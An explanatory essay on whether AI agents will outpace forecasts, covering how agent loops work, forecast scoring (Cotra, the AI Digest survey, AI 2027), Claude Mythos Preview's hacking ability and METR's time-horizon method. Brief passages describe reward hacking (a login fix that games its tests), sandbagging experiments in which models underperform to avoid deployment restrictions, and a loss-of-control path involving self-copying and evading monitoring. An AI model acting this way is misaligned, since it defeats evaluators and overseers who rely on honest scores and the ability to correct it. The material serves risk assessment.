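# Will AI agents be much more capable than expected, and what would that mean for risk?

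## What AI agents are, and what "more capable than expected" means

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent keeps working while the user does something else. Asked to repair a program, it opens the files, edits them, runs the program, and edits them again if the program crashes. Developers sell agents for programming, research, customer support and operating ordinary desktop software.

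Definitions of "agent" differ somewhat. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that some customers use the word only for systems that work alone for long periods, while others use it for software that takes a model through a fixed script. Anthropic calls the scripted version a workflow and uses "agent" only for systems in which the model determines the next step. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

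Whether AI agents turn out much more capable than expected matters for safety because people design safeguards in advance for the agents they expect to have. Judging whether agents will exceed expectations requires a rough understanding of how they work, because that determines how they can surprise people.

### One bug, step by step

Most current AI agents are built around a language model, which takes in text and produces more text but cannot open a file on its own. The ordinary software around the model, called the scaffold (many developers say "harness"), gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

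Take a case that Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches as a test for coding agents. A login system lets in anyone who leaves the password field empty. The scaffold starts by sending the model a text that states the goal and describes the available tools, here one for reading files, one for editing them and one for running tests. The run might then go like this:

1. The model produces a request to read the login code. The request is itself only text, in a format that the scaffold recognises.
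2. The scaffold opens the file and adds its contents to a running record. This is the observation.
3. The model receives the whole record and produces a few sentences of reasoning (the code never checks whether there is a password at all), followed by an edit.
4. The scaffold makes the edit and, at the model's next request, runs two tests. One submits an empty password and passes. The other submits no password value whatsoever and fails, and the error message goes into the record.
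5. The model produces a second edit that covers the missing value. Both tests pass. The model now produces a closing message instead of a tool request, and the scaffold ends the loop.

An AI agent pursues a goal by repeatedly taking an action, observing the result and choosing the next action. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes this cycle as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and notes that the phases blend together. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses the same basic cycle and adds some machinery for managing context, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026). Managing context matters because a model can take in only so much text at once, and a long job produces more than fits. The scaffold therefore has to cut, condense or file away parts of the record without losing track of the job.

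Suppose a job takes 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If a single mistake ruined the job, the agent would finish only about 37% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). At 99.9% per step, it would finish about 90% of the time. Real agents can do better than this because an observation, such as the failing test in step 4, often exposes a mistake in time to fix it. Still, a small gain per step can become a large gain on long jobs, which is one reason people misjudge agents.

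### Where the agency comes from

*ReAct*, a 2022 paper, set out an early version of this loop that relied on prompting alone. People wrote out a few example runs that mixed thoughts, actions and observations, and the model continued in the same form. Everything agent-like came from text and software that people had written. The paper suggested combining the method with reinforcement learning as a possible next step.

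Reinforcement learning is training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. In rough outline, the model attempts the whole login repair many times, the tests score the final code, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the sequences of steps that led to high scores more likely. If running the tests before finishing raises the score, training instils that habit without anyone having to write it into the instructions.

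Most serious agents now get their agency from both a scaffold and reinforcement learning. A scaffold's goal, plan and sub-tasks are sentences that anyone can read and rewrite, but habits from reinforcement learning are stored in the model's weights, where nobody can read them directly. In a combined system, those habits may partly determine what the agent does even when it prints a tidy plan, so the plan is a less reliable guide to its behavior than it would be in a purely scripted system. Scaffolds are also faster to improve. A programmer can improve one in an afternoon and raise the performance of a model that has been on sale for months, while more reinforcement learning requires a training run.

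It also requires a way to score the results. A verifiable task is one whose result a program can check automatically and soon. The login repair is verifiable, but a market survey isn't, or not easily, since experts may disagree about whether it is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a review by more than 100 experts under a mandate from the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. It describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a method for mathematics and code in particular, and reports that experts disagreed about how far the gains spread beyond such domains.

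A score can be too high because of reward hacking, which means earning the score in a way the task's designer did not intend. In the login case, the model could write code that rejects only the two inputs in the tests and still accepts a password consisting of one space. This code would get full marks without closing the hole. During training, the scoring program would give it the same score as an honest repair, so training would reinforce it just as much. Scores can also be too low. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy during a test and failed the test as written, although its solution served the customer better than the one the test's designers had in mind.

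### Once, or every time

"Capable" hides an ambiguity that causes a good deal of confusion. Capability is what a system can do under specified conditions, and how well. Reliability is how consistently it does so. Anthropic separates them with two measures. One, written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The other, pass^k, is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, the two come to 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pᵏ. With p at 75% and three attempts, the agent succeeds at least once about 98% of the time and succeeds all three times about 42% of the time. (Independence is generous. An agent may well fail the same task for the same reason on every attempt.)

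Whether pass^k or pass@k matters more depends on who is using the agent. A bank that wants agents to handle refunds needs them to succeed nearly every time, so pass^k is the closer measure. A criminal trying to get into any one of a thousand companies needs only one success, so pass@k is more relevant, provided that the failures don't raise an alarm. An agent may therefore be too unreliable for most employers but already good enough for some attackers, so the fact that it still makes silly mistakes is less reassuring than it sounds.

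Any such number also depends on the model's scaffold and on how much inference compute it is allowed, meaning the computing power it uses while working on a task rather than during training. The same model may score higher with better tools or more room to reason. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, describes its process in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff choose a suitable scaffold using a small practice set of tasks, fix failures unrelated to ability, and afterwards check whether the model had enough budget. METR reports its results as a time horizon, which is the task length, measured in human experts' working time, at which it predicts an agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

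A related idea is overhang, which means ability that developers could gain quickly and with little further investment, through some easy improvement that nobody has made yet, such as building an obvious tool. It differs from elicitation, which deals with what a model can do now if someone sets it up properly.

### Whose expectation, and what kind of surprise

Whether agents are "more capable than expected" depends on whose expectations are meant. Published forecasts are the clearest case, because they give a date, a quantity and sometimes a probability. If agents beat them, the forecasters were wrong about some aspect of AI progress.

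"More capable than expected" means something different in a developer's own risk assessment. Many leading developers publish safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues explain that these typically consist of if-then commitments, in which the company applies certain protections when a model reaches a threshold of dangerous ability. Here a surprise means that a model reaches the threshold before the protections are ready, or without anyone at the company noticing. This can happen even if outside forecasters predicted the trend exactly.

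The public's expectation is the vaguest of the three and the quickest to shift. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, a Transformer article by the team behind the safety report, describes abilities that would have startled people a year earlier becoming footnotes in product updates. People raise their expectations without remembering that they did, so the public's surprise or boredom is poor evidence of whether progress has sped up. The expectations of voters and officials still matter, because they affect which rules exist when a more capable agent arrives.

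Surprises also differ in how they develop. One kind is a trend that is steeper than forecast, which gives some warning, but only a faint one at the start, when it would be most useful. Suppose forecasters expect the best agents' time horizon to double every eight months, but it actually doubles every four. After four months, it will have doubled instead of growing by the forecast 40% or so, and measurement error could easily hide that gap. After two years, it will have grown 64-fold instead of eightfold.

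Capabilities can also jump above the trend with almost no warning, when one new model or technique does far better than its predecessors' progress suggested. Bengio and colleagues use the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that appear abruptly while overall performance improves steadily, and they report that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. In their example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

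But that example could just as well be one of existing ability that went unnoticed. In some sense, the models could add large numbers all along, and nobody had asked in the right way. Faulty tests can also hide ability. Anthropic cites tasks in which the instructions asked the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, but the grader checked only one specific place. A score of zero on such a task doesn't measure ability. A more worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its true level on a test. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions on their deployment.

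A real jump in ability and the discovery of an old ability look the same on a graph of scores over time. One way to tell them apart is to run the older model with the new scaffold or prompt. If its score also rises, the ability was already there, and any danger that came with it had been present for as long as people had used that model. If its score doesn't rise, the new model has probably gained something. This check takes little compute compared with training a model, but it isn't conclusive, because the older model might need some other form of help to show the ability.

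### Why long tasks carry the risk

The question matters because of two possible kinds of catastrophe, loss of control and large-scale misuse. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can correct them any longer. Large-scale misuse is the deliberate use of AI for mass harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them against human control, and a deployment that offers the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely these conditions are to occur together. The ability to complete long tasks is part of the first condition, because a system would have to obtain computing power, copy itself, avoid monitoring and keep going while people tried to stop it, perhaps for weeks, and one mistake might expose it. Misuse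 can also involve long tasks. An attack on a company's network requires reconnaissance, entry and theft, and if agents can manage only separate steps, the attacker needs the skill to combine them. An agent that can carry out the whole attack removes that need, and the attacker can run many copies of it. Misuse depends less on long tasks than loss of control does, however, since a single well-informed answer can also help someone trying to build a weapon.

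Judging whether agents are more capable than expected starts with a forecast that someone actually made and that could turn out wrong, because without one any result can be called a surprise or no surprise. The next steps are to measure how long a task agents can finish, extrapolate the trend, and look for abilities that ordinary tests miss. After that, test scores need to be compared with performance on real work, especially AI research, where agents could bring about AI R&D acceleration, the speeding up of AI progress by the use of AI in AI research and development. The last step is to ask whether a surprise is good or bad news for safety (some hold that surprising success would in itself be bad news), and which precautions would hold if agents beat the forecast.

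## Writing down what was forecast and scoring it

A forecast can be scored only if the forecaster wrote down, in advance, a quantity that someone will measure, a date, a median (the value they think the result is equally likely to fall above or below) and a range with a probability attached. Many public statements about AI agents lack most of these. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. That statement gives a fairly clear date but no clear quantity, median or range, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to give the claim a precise meaning before arguing against it.

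When an outcome has no obvious number to forecast, a forecaster can pick a measurable proxy. In a pilot study of what might follow if AI progress became three times as fast, METR (2025) used unprecedented growth in world energy consumption as a sign of extremely rapid economic growth. This proxy is crude, but somebody will publish the figure whether or not it supports the forecast.

### Cotra's numbers for 2026

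On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published a set of forecasts in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence with nearly all the detail needed to score them. The longest time horizon METR had reported by then was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for 31 December 2026 was 24 hours. She gave a 60% chance to a result between 15 and about 40 hours, and a 20% chance to a longer one.

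Her median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (December's revenue times twelve) was $110 billion, with a range of $60 billion to $300 billion, compared with $30.5 billion a year earlier. She also forecast which practical tasks agents could do by the end of the year, with about 80% confidence in each. They would probably be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, but probably not a wedding for 100. She gave a 10% chance to the full automation of AI R&D, which she defined as the leading company being able to dismiss its whole technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its rate of progress. She gave unrecoverable loss of control a 0.5% chance.

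About a month after making her time-horizon forecast, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for software work already felt much too conservative. Her median for the end of the year had been 24 hours. The trend since 2019, in which the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, pointed to somewhat under 20 hours, and she had added a few because recent growth looked faster. But in February METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 12 hours, one doubling short of her median with ten months to go. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra's new guess was over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

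The February result alone didn't refute the January forecast, because METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, contained Cotra's entire January range. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Cotra's better reason for revising the forecast was that ten months of progress were still to come.

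METR published a further update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying an account in The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours, that is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her February guess. So her January median was too low and her February guess was probably too high, although she was guessing at true ability, which METR's tasks may no longer measure.

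Scoring only the median would give an error of 16 hours, or 67%, which is harsh on a forecaster who gave a one-in-five chance of 40 hours or more. Hours are also an awkward unit for errors in a quantity that keeps doubling. Going from 24 hours to 40 takes about three-quarters of a doubling, or a little under three months at the recent rate. Anyone who has to have a safeguard ready by a certain date would find it more useful to know that 40 hours came about three months earlier than forecast.

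### What 421 forecasters expected of 2025

One forecaster's record could be luck, but the AI Digest survey provides a larger sample. In it, 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published the results. The respondents were mostly junior people with some AI experience, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so this group was probably more likely than most to expect too much.

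| Quantity | When they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple jobs on a desktop computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
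| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecasts for agent benchmarks were decent. They were too high for SWE-bench, too low for OSWorld, and far too low only for Cybench. Epoch AI read the explanations some forecasters left and found two likely reasons for the Cybench miss. Some had called the tasks hard without extrapolating the existing trend. Others had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, so their forecasts were more about what companies would publish than about what models could do.

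Forecasters' largest error was underestimating revenue, partly because the survey used an outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. With the better baseline of $6.4 billion, revenue grew about 4.8-fold in the year, and at that rate it would have passed the median forecast about five months early.

The last column of the table shows how often people's 80% ranges contained the result. If people judge their own uncertainty well, this should be about 80% of the time. On most benchmarks the share was about that high or higher, but on revenue people were much too confident. All the ranges in a row are scored against the same outcome, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. If a hundred people misjudge the same company's sales, that is closer to a single mistake.

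The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its own risk ratings. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy, and OpenAI raised both. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons the median was 30%, and OpenAI raised that rating too. That outcome alone doesn't show the 30% forecast was wrong, but the respondents' explanations are stronger evidence of error, since many hadn't expected models to give novices meaningful help. Epoch AI mentions an earlier study in which biology experts and practised forecasters also drastically underestimated this help.

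Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better or worse, within statistical error, than those who expected them later. Recent news had a clearer effect. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score rose from about 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Cotra, who came third in the survey, greatly underestimated revenue, as the crowd did, but she also overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark.

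### AI 2027 and the speed of research

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how agents might take over AI research at a fictional company during 2027. Its detail makes its mistakes easy to spot, which was partly the intention. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, says in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that concrete stories help when people talk past each other in abstractions like "fast versus slow takeoff".

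Progress in 2025 was mostly slower than *AI 2027* had forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that progress on the measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the forecast pace. The best SWE-bench score was expected to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. It had reached 74.5% by then and was still only 81% in December, as the table above shows. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than forecast, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. The prediction that personal-assistant agents would struggle to win many users held up.

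The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The team averaged by category because 7 of its 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average over the predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The time-horizon result varies even more, depending on which forecast it is compared with. On tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected central path from the team's 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve it originally published, which contained an error. The corrected path is the right comparison for improving the model, but whether agents beat or missed expectations has to be judged against the published curve, because that is the one people saw.

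METR (2026) also changed its task suite in January, which can alter the estimate for a model even if the model hasn't changed. METR originally estimated 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, while Lee, writing in April, gives 3 hours. Scoring an old forecast against a new suite mixes progress in agents with changes in the test, so forecasters should state which version of the suite they mean.

In August 2026 AI Futures Project regraded the scenario at 70–90% of the forecast pace. Some of the increase since February's grade was probably real, but the team had also dropped old items from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where the coding score had fallen well short of the forecast. Dropping them makes sense if the aim is to track the present. However, because the two grades cover different items, the difference between them can't be read as acceleration.

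A different adjustment lowered the score. The team came to think that it had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, and that the real speed-up had only reached the scenario's starting level by late 2025. In a reply to a reader, a team member said this arguably made the grading unfairly harsh, because there had been real progress over the year from a lower starting point than the team had assumed (AI Futures Project, 2026).

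The speed of research then appeared to be ahead of the scenario, after earlier grades had put it behind. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it historically had (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up research by about 1.7x, a level reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Part of the change must come from better information, because the earlier grades had rested on the team's own estimates, while METR had seen Anthropic's internal data.

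Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. That is an extra 15–30%, while METR's central estimate is an extra 70%, more than twice the top of his range. At the bottom of METR's range, though, Greenblatt would have been about right, and METR looked at one company, which may be ahead of the others. His forecast looks too low, but METR's estimate isn't precise enough to tell by how much.

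Greenblatt had also raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028, from around 15% to just under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. The same piece forecasts that by the end of 2026 agents will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. The working week that Faisal reports is far shorter, but it doesn't show that the forecast was too high, because METR's suite contains less precisely specified work. Time horizons depend on the kind of task, so a forecast that doesn't specify it is hard to prove wrong.

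The *AI 2027* team's long-range dates have moved by much more than any of these short-range errors. They moved later during 2025, and then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, the whole team thought one was likely in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed things down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of that at somewhat under 50% and worried that some forecasters were now overreacting. That worry is reasonable given the FrontierMath forecasts and Cotra's 100 hours.

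### Whether Claude Mythos Preview was a jump

Most of the cases so far are trends that ran faster or slower than someone expected. The best recent test of a sudden jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and compared new models with the linear trend in scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached a score that the trend would have reached about seven months later (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend (interval 1 to 5 months).

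Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and Epoch AI found a clear improvement in this ability. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests, but some of those results came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. On other tests, both models scored close to the maximum, so any difference between them would be hard to see.

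The evidence on finding flaws, which is a separate skill, is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving out up to $100 million in credits for such searches, so people were looking much harder. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited and had already been searched by earlier AI tools, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. A start-up called AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Older models might therefore have found many of the same flaws with the same funding, in which case the spike came from paying to use an ability that already existed. Epoch AI does say that Mythos Preview generally raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious,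 both of which save human work.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a step up, with the larger gains on simulated multi-step attacks, though it noted that cyber performance had already been improving rapidly. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes that the model broke the trend, after accounting for the time that had passed and developers' renewed ability to build larger models. He then concedes that this renewed ability is in effect a break in the trend. The disagreement is over which factors, such as model size, the trend should hold fixed. The distinction matters little to a defender with systems to patch, but it is useful to a forecaster, because anyone who knows how large the next model will be has some warning of a jump that comes from size.

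METR's general tasks show no comparable leap, but they might not be able to detect one. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of what METR could measure, compared with 12 hours for Opus 4.6 two months earlier.

The seven-month lead is over a trend line that Epoch AI fitted after the event, not over a forecast. Nobody had been asked beforehand about the index it used, and a line with a different starting date might give a different number. The closest thing to a forecast on record is the Cybench question in the 2025 survey, where the median was also well below the result. Hacking ability was already exceeding expectations before Mythos Preview existed, which makes the jump a little less surprising than it seemed in April.

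### The case that agents would progress slowly

A year before Mythos Preview, Cotra debated the speed of progress with Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan held that the outside world limits how fast agents can improve. An agent that books travel has to encounter real failures to learn from them. Collecting those failures takes time, and people are reluctant to use the system while it is still unreliable. Errors also do more harm in some jobs than in others. A poor report from a research agent wastes an afternoon, whereas a shopping agent's mistake can waste somebody's money. Narayanan had seen no evidence that more computing power alone would make agents reliable.

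Cotra replied that companies might get around the limit. If training on games, code and simulated tasks carried over to messy work, an agent might need only a little real experience in each job. She suspected that agents were unreliable because they lacked one or two skills, such as noticing their own mistakes, and that they might become dependable at many things at once when they gained those skills.

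Narayanan also objected to this kind of scoring because he thinks questions with clean yes-or-no answers are too narrow to capture what people disagree about. He would rather compare whole worldviews, each with a collection of indicators, and let people judge which fits better. He has a point, since Cotra's time-horizon forecast could prove exactly right without settling whether agents can plan a wedding. But a worldview without numerical forecasts is easy to defend afterwards, because its holder can decide then what counts as evidence.

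Among the things Narayanan said would shift his views was a general-purpose assistant, in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights well enough that he would want to use it. The *AI 2027* team's own grading of 2025 favours him on this, as such agents found few regular users that year. He also said he would change many of his views if AI companies were found to be letting their systems lead teams, handle procurement and move large sums of money. Anthropic has gone part of the way, according to METR, which describes a large speed-up that came mainly from AI assisting staff, with little fully autonomous work so far.

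His expectation that effects outside the AI companies would be gradual is harder to grade. He gave no figure, and customers' spending rose nearly fivefold in the year of the exchange. His view has newer support from Naam, who uses OpenAI's internal data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the length of real research tasks its models can handle grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would imply.

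### Which way the errors run

People who judge forecasts from memory will conclude that AI always beats them, because they remember startling results such as o3 and Mythos Preview and forget a benchmark that rose seven points less than expected. They also forget prominent predictions that failed. Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) notes that for 2025, Elon Musk had predicted chatbots smarter than humans, Sam Altman had predicted fully autonomous AIs in the workforce, and Dario Amodei had predicted AI that wrote 90% of all code. None of these predictions had come true two weeks into 2026.

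The remedy is to count every prediction, as the State of AI Report does with its own yearly ones. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. But the predictions have no stated probabilities, so the 48% hit rate could reflect either poor judgement or a reasonable choice to predict unlikely events. The tally also doesn't show whether the misses were forecasts of too much change or too little.

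Whether forecasts were too high or too low depends on the quantity and the year. For 2025, forecasters who followed the field closely made errors in no consistent direction on benchmarks, but their forecasts were too low on revenue, hacking and help with biological weapons. For 2026, numerical forecasts about agents have mostly been too low, including Cotra's on time horizons and Greenblatt's on research speed. These errors aren't independent, because the forecasters read one another, rely heavily on METR's data and belong to much the same circle. A single unexpectedly good year for coding agents could have made all their forecasts too low.

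Most errors in forecasts about a year ahead are measured in months. *AI 2027* was at least six months too early on SWE-bench. Other developments came sooner than forecast. Revenue passed the 2025 median about five months early, and the time horizon seems to have passed Cotra's about three months early. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of its trend in one skill. With a doubling time of four months, half a year is the difference between an agent that can finish a week of work and one that can finish nearly three weeks of work. Hardly any forecasts that reach several years ahead have resolved, and the *AI 2027* team's medians for an automated coder moved by about a year and a half in a single quarter.

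## Measuring how long a task an agent can finish

Cotra's January forecast of METR's time horizon was too low by about three-quarters of a doubling. An error that small is worth explaining only if METR can measure the horizon at least that precisely, which it often can't do for the most capable agents.

METR grades tasks by how long they take humans because early agents seemed to fail when tasks were long. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents struggled more with stringing many actions together than with any single step, and that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. Hours are also easier for people outside the field to interpret than a benchmark score such as 81% on SWE-bench, because most people have some idea of what a programmer can do in an afternoon.

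A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

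### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives examples such as looking up a fact, implementing a function and training a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories). Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result, so all of them are verifiable.

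To find out how long a task takes people, METR hires professionals, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. It typically collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale that counts doublings, because two hours is one doubling from each result. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

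METR then has the agents attempt each task in six separate runs, roughly a thousand runs in total, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. The runs would take about a day if nothing went wrong, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least a week or two because the software breaks or a task turns out to need fixing. Afterwards, METR checks for reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs and correct the scores where necessary.

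Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half. Because the curve uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. The fitting procedure finds the h and b that best match the agent's successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, since an agent that can do one of them can probably do the rest.

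### Claude Opus 4.6 on a week-long task

METR's horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 are about 12 hours at 50% success and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the curve. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so at 1 hour 10 minutes, b(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39. Twelve hours is 3.36 doublings longer than 1 hour 10 minutes, so b is 1.39 divided by 3.36, or about 0.41.

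Now take a task of 40 hours, or one working week. It is 1.74 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so

p = 1 / (1 + exp(0.41 × 1.74)) ≈ 0.33

By this estimate, Opus 4.6 would succeed about a third of the time on week-long tasks and fail about a third of the time on four-hour tasks. Its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which that rate reaches 50%.

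The gentle slope also helps explain why METR's intervals are so wide. Near the middle of the curve, doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about ten percentage points. An error of five points in the measured success rate, which can easily happen with a few dozen long tasks, therefore moves the horizon by half a doubling, or roughly 40%. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With b held at 0.41, those two ends imply a 23% and a 57% chance of finishing a 40-hour task. The uncertainty looks less extreme when expressed as a success rate, which is also closer to what an employer or a risk assessor wants to know. However, the longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, so both percentages depend on extending the curve past the data.

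Running each task six times adds less information than six independent runs would, because an agent's runs on the same task tend to agree. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, all six would have agreed on only about 3% of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, found the same pattern across 26 models. A model's runs on a task all agreed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% predicted by the standard fit with independent runs.

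So an agent's success depends much more on which task it gets than on luck. Six runs of one task provide much less information than single runs of six different tasks, so METR would have to add tasks to narrow its intervals much. For the same reason, a second attempt at a failed task succeeds less often than the pass@k formula would suggest.

### From thirty seconds to a working week

Lee recounts that on METR's chart, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds. The table shows METR's 50% horizons for later models on its original suite and on Time Horizon 1.1, the larger suite it introduced in January 2026.

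| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval on Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
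| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | at least 16 h | outside the reliable range |

The newer figures for the first five models are those METR published in January. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction probably explains why Lee's figure for GPT-5 is lower.

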